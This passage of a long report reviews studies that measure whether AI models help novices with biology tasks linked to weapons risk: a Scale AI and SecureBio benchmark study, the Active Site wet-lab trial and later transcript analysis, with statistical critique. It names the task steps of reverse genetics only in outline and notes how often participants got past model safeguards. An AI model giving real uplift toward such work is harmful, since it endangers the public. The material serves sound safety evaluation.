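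Amazon's thresholds for the chance of success vary by domain because Gupta and colleagues based them on historical plots. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to the use of a chemical, which gives a threshold of 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to the use of radioactive material, which gives 7%. Radiological plans therefore had by far the lowest threshold for delivery. Their score of 23% would have fallen below the chemical and biological thresholds, while the chemical plans' 11% would have exceeded the radiological one. Asking whether a model's users would do better than past plotters makes some sense, but a success rate that includes plots stopped by the police differs from an expert's estimate of a written plan. The estimates also cover only plans written with the model, so they can't show what the model added.

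A weak control group can make a model look good. In one of RAND's four scenarios, the internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise. It scored lowest of the four internet-only cells, and both cells with a model in that scenario beat it. Without that scenario, the models' average disadvantage would have been nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22.

The right comparison also depends on what evaluators want to know. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools that were available in 2023, and OpenAI disqualified control participants who used any generative AI, including AI features in search engines. These comparisons suit measuring how much AI has changed what people can do. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to the models people already have, so the control group should have those models too. The measured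 uplift will usually be smaller, as it is for Opus 4 in the last row of the table. Each release in a series could add little by this standard while the total uplift since 2023 kept growing, so evaluators need both comparisons.

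## The Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices on computer-based tasks

In February 2026, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, published a study that gave novices benchmark tasks and compared those who could use AI with those who had only the internet. Planning studies depend on experts' opinions of a plan, and the experts can disagree widely. This study largely avoided that problem because most of its tasks had known answers.

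### Two cohorts and eight benchmarks

The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked on 206 questions from six benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. This part was within-subject, so each person answered some questions with AI and others without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and knew Python, worked on the three tasks in ABC-Bench and on Long-Form Virology, a design problem in six successive parts. Their part of the study was between-subject, so each person worked either with AI or without it.

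Participants had an hour and a half for a virology question and 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The study therefore measures what novices gain from having such models at all. A developer deciding whether to release one model couldn't tell from the results how much that model contributed.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows the average scores on some of the tasks, with the two ratios calculated from them:

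| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The last two tasks give partial credit, so their scores aren't success rates and the ratios are only rough. Both groups scored zero on ABC-Bench's task about suppliers' screening checks, which was too hard to reveal any difference between them.

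### Why 4.16 does not mean "4.16 times more accurate"

Across all the benchmarks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Statistically adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

The researchers described this as novices being "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds. With accuracies of 5% and 17%, the two ratios are

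$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4 \qquad\qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9$$

The odds ratio here isn't exactly 4.16 because the percentages are rounded. To convert an odds ratio (OR) into a risk ratio, one also needs the control group's accuracy $p_0$:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{OR}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{OR}}$$

If the control group's accuracy is exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 implies that novices with AI had an accuracy of 18%, which is about 3.6 times the control group's accuracy (the risk ratio). The ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of roughly 12% and 27%.

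The mistake is fairly small here because accuracy was low in both groups. If the control group had answered 40% of the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 73% with AI, less than twice as high. The two measures diverge more on the DNA design task, which has an odds ratio more than twice that of the virology test but a lower risk ratio.

Neither ratio shows that AI made novices reliable. By the adjusted figures, they still got more than four questions in five wrong.

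### What ten people can establish

Six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so differences in their general ability mostly cancel out. Each also answered many questions, so a few lucky answers are unlikely to have produced the result. The interval for the odds ratio is well above 1, so the study is strong evidence that AI helps similar people answer similar questions.

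The average gain among novices in general is harder to estimate, because some people get more out of AI than others. If $n$ people each answer $m$ questions in each condition, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{n\,m}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{people}}$ is how much the true gain varies from person to person, and $\sigma_{\text{answers}}$ is the random variation in a person's answers. Asking each person more questions reduces only the second term. Suppose that true gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and that accuracy rises from 5% to 17%. If ten people each answer 20 questions in each condition, the standard error is 4.4 points. Ten times as many questions per person would lower it to 3.3 points, while ten times as many people would lower it to 1.4.

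A small sample also gives little information about unusual people, who may matter most for risk. If one novice in twenty could get far more out of the models than the rest, a random sample of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time.

The ten weren't a random sample either. Most were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no reward for right answers, so a determined attacker would have had more reason to persist. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, some participants in the two cohorts had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. That experience probably raised their scores with AI.

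*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than usual. The study's overall result meets this threshold, since its confidence interval implies a p-value far below one in a million. But the guidelines also advise treating a single study as evidence about one particular combination of people, tasks and models. That advice applies here because another ten novices could show a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

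### The long task that showed no gain

On Long-Form Virology, the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think AI had less to add on this task because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret the literature, not find it.

This explanation is plausible. One control participant remarked that AI seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved a lot of searching. If the explanation is right, much of the gain elsewhere may have come from finding information quickly, and an attacker who already had the right paper would gain less. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. To test it, they would need to give the paper to some participants and withhold it from others.

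The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, so they graded the last part of the task on seven criteria instead of ten. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and the control group on three. Only about 15 people took the task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. This is too little evidence to conclude that AI doesn't help with long projects, but the task was the study's longest piece of connected work, and the gains on separate questions did not carry over to it.

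### Novices against experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert baselines, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%). Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.5% against 25.3%).

The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these three tests. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of extra time, but it does show that a novice with AI and more time can give better answers than an expert without AI.

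Novices also found it hard to tell which of their answers were right. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% accuracy, compared with roughly 35% for the control group. A mistake that only earns no marks on a benchmark could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

### Why models alone often did better

Novices using AI would often have scored higher if they had submitted the best model's answers. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 63.3% and novices using AI scored 42.2%.

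Part of this gap comes from choosing the best model after seeing the results. Participants didn't know which model to trust, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. On the pathogen test, participants scored 41.3% and the models averaged 41.1%, so a person who picked a model at random and copied its answers would have done about as well.

Some participants also relied on the models too little. Most tried to check what the models told them, but novices often lack the knowledge to do this well. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had noticed that participants in other uplift studies often underuse AI too, for example because they don't realise they can upload photographs of an experiment.

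On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, novices with AI did better, by contrast, than models alone. They scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions.

Eighteen questions with one participant on each are weak evidence for that conclusion. A score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers out of 18 and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the lead over the best model could easily be luck. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because some participants had found questions from it online.

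### A model's score and a user's gain

The gap between models and their users also appears in other fields. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what kind of help to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

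The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the users' odds of naming one. Most of the information was lost at two points. In about a third of conversations, no relevant condition came up, often because the user had left out important symptoms. When one did come up, many users left it out of their final answer.

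Bean and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. The two were largely uncorrelated, so exam scores would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer ones may ask users better questions.

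In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 ordinary multiple-choice questions into conversations between people and two models. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they first tried the question themselves. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the improvement in its users' accuracy was only about 0.26. Imprecise measurements of accuracy on each question lowered this correlation, but Chang and colleagues estimate that they explain only a small part of the mismatch between the models' accuracy and their users' accuracy.

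Similar findings appear across many experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 70% of those working without it. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied greatly between experiments. The gain was larger when the AI was better than the person at the task, so a model's ability still affects how much it helps its users.

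Three scores are therefore involved: the person's alone ($H$), the model's alone ($M$), and the score of the two together ($T$). Uplift is $T - H$, while a benchmark reports $M$. On the Virology Capabilities Test, $H$ was 5.1% and $T$ was 27.7%, an uplift of 22.6 points. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% alone on the full test, so an evaluator who used $M - H$ as an estimate of uplift would have arrived at almost 39 points. (The novices answered 60 of the test's 322 questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

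The higher benchmark scores of today's models therefore don't measure how much uplift they provide. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test means its users could gain more, but how much they do gain depends on what they ask and which answers they believe. An experienced user who knows that models outperform novices might accept the answers, in which case $T$ would approach $M$. The model's own score may then be a better guide to what that user can do than the average of ten volunteers.

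### How far the study tests prediction

The study answers part of the prediction question because it tests people using a model rather than the model alone. However, it still measures their performance with benchmarks, which leaves open whether the scores reflect the dangerous capability the benchmarks are meant to measure.

The questions concern real laboratory problems, and Scale Labs acknowledges that participants would still have to turn their knowledge into action. It would therefore be too harsh to call the result "a credible answer to the wrong question", which is how *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound causal effect on a badly chosen outcome. But any weakness in the benchmarks carries over to the measured uplift. For instance, if the answer options give a model clues, its user benefits from them too.

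Benchmark questions also spare users from having to decide which facts to tell the model, a step that caused much of the poor performance in the medical study. Participants in the biology study could paste in a question that already contained the relevant facts, and most asked a model for a direct answer at some point. One participant described mostly finding answers instead of learning the principles behind them. The same models would probably help a novice less at a laboratory bench.

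The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the figure comes from participants' written notes, which an AI system sorted into categories. A person who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The high scores of participants with AI are better evidence that safeguards left most of the models' help available.

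The scores should predict real performance better for some tasks than for others. People also design pieces of DNA on computers in real life, so a high score on that ABC-Bench task is close to doing the real work. Troubleshooting answers are further from it because someone still has to carry them out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial in a working laboratory by the research group Active Site, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

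*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both experiments, describes a case that neither covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or a laboratory's robots carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, so the gains on computer-based tasks would better predict what the novice could achieve.

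## The Active Site trial of novices in a working laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave novices access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and recorded whether their experiments worked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results of the trial, which was then the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Most earlier laboratory studies of AI and novices were short or were pilots with ten people or fewer.

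### Five tasks and two groups

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five harmless tasks:

- **Micropipetting**, a warm-up: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture:** growing human cells and keeping them alive over several generations.
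- **Molecular cloning:** joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings, called plasmids.
- **Virus production:** using cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.
- **RNA measurement:** finding out how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The middle three are the core tasks, which model the main steps of reverse genetics, in which a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

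All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the draw. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers (the filters that block hazardous requests). The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group could ask other people for help.

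Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors did not. Two couriers collected samples under code numbers and mixed the groups' samples before assessment. Most pass criteria were based on laboratory measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, so the results depended far less on judgement than the grades in planning studies do.

### What the participants achieved

Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome in advance. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table shows the other results and marks the analyses the researchers planned before they knew who was in which group.

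| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Yes, primary |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Yes, secondary |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Yes, supporting |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Yes, secondary |
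| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Yes, secondary |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | Yes, secondary |
| A typical task, from a pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | No |
| All three core tasks, from the same model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | No |

The cell culture results come closest to showing a clear benefit from AI. Among all 153 participants, counting dropouts as failures, 53 people succeeded in the AI group and 42 in the control group, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the counts were 51 and 40, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). The AI group led by 11 people in both analyses, but the second excluded mostly failures, so the same lead was a larger share of a smaller group.

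The analysis that includes every participant is more trustworthy because random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only if nobody is left out afterwards. The groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12), so the bias from leaving people out is probably small. A bigger problem is that the researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that each task was a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets. In a planned but exploratory analysis, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Together, these results suggest, but do not firmly establish, that AI helped with cell culture.

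The pooled estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing how few people had finished. The model combines all five tasks, on the assumption that AI's effects on them are related but not identical, and allows for differences in people's skill. Given those assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio for a typical task is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

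The same model gives 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because it also uses evidence from the tasks on which the AI group did better. Much of that evidence comes from the easiest tasks, micropipetting and cell culture, which account for 217 of the 279 task completions in the trial. The pooled estimate is therefore a reasonable summary, but it is weaker evidence about the hard steps than its narrower interval suggests.

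### Progress short of success

Somebody who nearly finishes a task counts as a failure, just like somebody who never starts. Active Site had therefore also registered a milestone for each task, such as one correct plasmid instead of two. More of the AI group reached the milestone in cell culture (75% versus 64%), cloning (29% versus 24%) and RNA measurement (18% versus 9%). The groups were level at 13% in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

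In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the last step of cloning. In a statistical model, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. The first step was only to report having started the task. AI may have made people more willing to start, which could matter in a longer project, but that would not show that it helped them make an experiment work.

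### Why the trial could easily miss an effect

Active Site chose the size of the trial before it knew how hard novices would find the tasks. It assumed from pilot work that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial had a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true difference was that large.

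Others also expected novices to do better than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 is a small group.

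The table shows how the lower success rates reduced the trial's power.

| Basis | Internet only | With AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% | About 75% |
| Observed control rate, odds tripled by AI | 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |
| Observed control rate, odds doubled by AI | 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |

The 75% figure is a rough calculation using the test Active Site first planned. The 73% and 36% figures are the researchers' own estimates.

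The last row matters most because it shows that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, but doubled odds would have produced only nine or ten on average.

Cloning and virus production caused most of the shortfall. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning, but only 18.4% did. They had expected AI to help most with cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer, and least with cell culture, which depends more on manual skill, but the results suggested the opposite.

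### What the result does exclude

The trial is much better evidence against a very large benefit. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the AI group's true success rate, which excludes both the forecasters' estimate of 27% and Active Site's assumption of 40.4%. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. An average gain of more than about seven points is therefore unlikely for similar people using the same models under the same conditions.

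The results table gives 2.62 as the upper limit of two different intervals. One comes from the raw counts for all three core tasks. The other comes from the pooled model and concerns a single typical task, so it isn't an upper limit for the effect on a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success on all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The pooled model's upper limit for the three core tasks was 2.35, but a real project would have more steps.

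Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that the data give some confidence that AI had no large effect, but that only a larger sample could show the effect's size precisely. This is a fair reading, because "no significant difference" leaves open whether AI helped the novices a little, helped them moderately or hindered them.

### Why the benchmarks suggested more

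By mid-2025, models were outscoring virologists on troubleshooting questions, but people using those models did no better than the control group on the trial's main outcome. The researchers offer two explanations.

The first is that benchmarks leave out some of the difficulty a novice faces. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. On this view, benchmark scores overestimate how much a model helps novices.

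The second possible reason is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. If this is the main reason, the trial underestimates what a more practised user could achieve.

People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This counts a little against the second explanation, but the comparison isn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI group's belief that the models were helping also fell between the second week and the eighth.

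In both explanations, the models' advice is at most a minor cause. But the researchers noticed that models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task. Participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues later found from notebooks and chat transcripts that many more participants had used the wrong DNA than the trial's coding suggested.

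*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trial with the study by Scale AI and SecureBio and suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, their time limits and how much of each problem they spelled out. The laboratory trial also tested some digital work, because its cloning task began with a digital problem that the models often got wrong.

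### What the tasks left out

The trial has a clear advantage in construct validity over a written test because it tests hands-on work, which an attacker without trained helpers would have to complete. But it covers only part of what making a weapon requires. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so participants never had to buy anything or set up a workplace.

Participants also didn't have to join the steps together. For virus production, Active Site gave them ready-made DNA instead of having them use what they had assembled. It also simplified the cloning, and the virus they made is easier to produce than influenza. The trial was easier than a real project in these respects, so someone who completed all three tasks would not necessarily have been able to make a virus from start to finish.

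Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants were not allowed to spend longer than eight weeks, study at home or ask people for advice under a false pretext, all of which an attacker could do. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, a weaker motive than a determined attacker would have.

These differences affect the success rates of both groups, but their effect on uplift is harder to predict. If AI is good at planning a long project or finding suppliers, leaving out those steps hides some of its benefit. But if the missing steps stop nearly everyone, whatever tools they have, better bench work would make little difference. A practitioner interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said of misuse studies in general that researchers have to choose one pathway to study, and that finding no uplift on it doesn't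 rule out uplift on the others.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

Nobody can compare the trial with a set of real attacks to see how well it predicts them. Parry and colleagues instead asked their forecasters how much the result mattered. Before the results came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. This estimate covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

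Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded, they gave a median risk of 0.7%.

Parry and colleagues show that informed forecasters regard the trial as relevant to risk, but as only one consideration among several. This is evidence about the forecasters' beliefs, which could be wrong, since they had just overestimated how well novices would do with AI.

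### Moving models and control groups that meet AI

The models available to the AI group changed during the trial. Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Like the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, the trial therefore can't show what any single model contributed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to use the same model version throughout a study. Paskov and colleagues, whose 16 interviewees had all run or were running uplift studies, add that a change is less harmful if everyone in the AI group gets it at the same time, as happened here. The comparison between the groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If Active Site had fixed the versions, its result would have been easier to interpret, but the models would have been out of date by the end of the trial.

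Unannounced changes to a model are worse, because a researcher who missed one would average the effects of two different systems. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests although its name had not changed. The interviewees propose that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. Another interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Active Site used several of the precautions that practitioners recommend, including separate rooms, its own laptops, blocked websites and a survey at the end. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI for help, two of them only once, and seven gave no answer.

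AI use in the control group makes the groups more alike and hides uplift, but the amount participants reported would have only a tiny effect. If AI raised the chance of success from 6.6% to 12.3%, four control participants with its full benefit would raise their group's average by only 0.3 percentage points. Leaving out the four who reported using AI didn't change the conclusions. Others may not have admitted it, but many would have had to cheat regularly to hide a large effect.

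The meaning of "internet only" is also changing because search engines now show AI summaries. Active Site had to block these, so its control group used a version of the internet that ordinary users no longer see. That version gives later trials only a partly fixed reference point, because people keep getting better at using AI. One interviewee expected even the same participants to perform differently six months later.

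Participants' expectations are another source of error. People who know they have AI may try harder tasks or trust bad advice, and people without it may feel disadvantaged. According to Paskov and colleagues, how to handle these effects depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to isolate what the model can do should try to remove them, but researchers who want to know what happens when people have access to AI should treat them as part of the result. Active Site's trial is closer to the second kind of study.

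The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty, rather than only whether it is statistically significant. Active Site did this, although many readers will remember only that the difference was not significant. The trial's random assignment and blinded assessment made bias unlikely, but its estimate was imprecise because there were only nine successes.

### Novices or trained biologists

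Some people who worry about biological attacks think that novices are the wrong group to study. Trained biologists know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a new model should be useful to them before it is useful to novices. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a laboratory, they may act too late. Past cases also point to trained people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and people with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme.

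The best reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every trained biologist and the same small share of each group wants to cause mass harm. If AI raised a trained biologist's chance of success by 5 percentage points and a novice's by only 0.01 percentage points, novices would still add twice as much risk ($1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$, against $0.05$).

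The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but the Active Site trial can't settle the question, because an AI group of 77 people is far too small to detect a gain of one in 10,000. The trial can show whether AI makes ordinary beginners competent, which would be alarming, and it found that AI did not do so in mid-2025. The risk from very rare successes among a huge number of novices remains a matter of judgement.

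The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, because all of its participants were close to beginners. Among them, prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture. In Anthropic's planning trial, biologists with doctorates wrote much better protocols with a model than without one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in which trained biologists do the laboratory work.

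Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, explains in a post for METR (2026) why a trial of experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and research on dangerous topics needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly, so two randomly chosen groups could be unequal unless they were large. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing the two results. Righetti wants pilot studies of experts to begin now.

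### Repeating the trial

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one. Righetti, in a proposal published by METR, suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks run in between. He accepts that this works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models with public weights because the developer can't take the weights back.

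The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so a trial isn't always more expensive than a benchmark. He considers finding people who can run a trial a greater obstacle than the cost. Four people spent more than a year on this one.

Active Site has committed to repeating the experiment. *Active Site*, a project description from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions a new study of novices in 2026 that should provide chat logs, weekly notebooks and results for each task. It lists studies of experts only as under consideration, and gives no results from the new study.

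After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish either figure from the control group's 6.6% without AI. Researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 11% with 80% power, using the same kind of one-sided test. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because it is hard to measure the effect of AI on a task that almost everyone fails.

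## What the Active Site transcripts later showed

Active Site kept its participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. In November 2026, about nine months after the trial's results came out, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used these records to find out where people in the AI group had gone wrong. Some readers had taken the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot can't teach, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

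The team concentrated on molecular cloning, where 12 of 77 people with AI had succeeded, compared with 14 of 76 without it. Before any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from 17 candidates and decide how to join them. They could do this on a computer by comparing sequences, and anyone who got it wrong would fail in the laboratory however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model to give correct advice on these choices if it had enough information, and the notebooks showed what each person had used.

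### Requesting the right materials and using them

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task. The trial originally counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, because their requests included the right pieces. But many had asked for several pieces at once and later used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded everyone by the pieces they used in their last attempt. By that standard, 27 people had chosen the wrong pieces, including the four the trial had already marked wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

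| AI group, cloning task | Original coding | Re-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also had the right method | Not checked separately | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | Up to 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Failures that came at the hands-on stage | 44 of 48 (92%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Nearly everyone who failed appeared to have failed during the lab work under the first coding, but under the second, about two-thirds of them already had no chance of succeeding when they started it.

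This is the kind of measurement error that diagnostic laboratories check tests for. If the notebooks are the reference standard, the original coding had perfect sensitivity, because it passed all 33 people who used the right pieces. Its specificity was only 15%, because it failed just four of the 27 who used the wrong ones. Participants could use the wrong pieces and still pass by requesting plenty of materials.

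The error doesn't affect the trial's estimate of uplift. Active Site judged the finished plasmids by sequencing them, so the number of successes stands, and the steps multiply to the same result on either coding:

$$\frac{60}{77}\times\frac{56}{60}\times\frac{12}{56} \;=\; \frac{60}{77}\times\frac{29}{60}\times\frac{12}{29} \;=\; \frac{12}{77} \approx 16\%$$

The transcript evidence affects the explanation of the trial's results and some of its secondary findings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but this is now weak evidence of how many people in either group knew which materials to use. Requesting the correct materials was also one of the 22 steps in the analysis of partial progress. Active Site argues that single tasks and steps reveal differences better than the three-task outcome,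 which one or two lucky participants can swing. This is true only if each step is coded accurately.

### How far to trust the 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%" because nobody can know how the other 31 people would have done with the right pieces and method. Some would surely have made another mistake in the laboratory.

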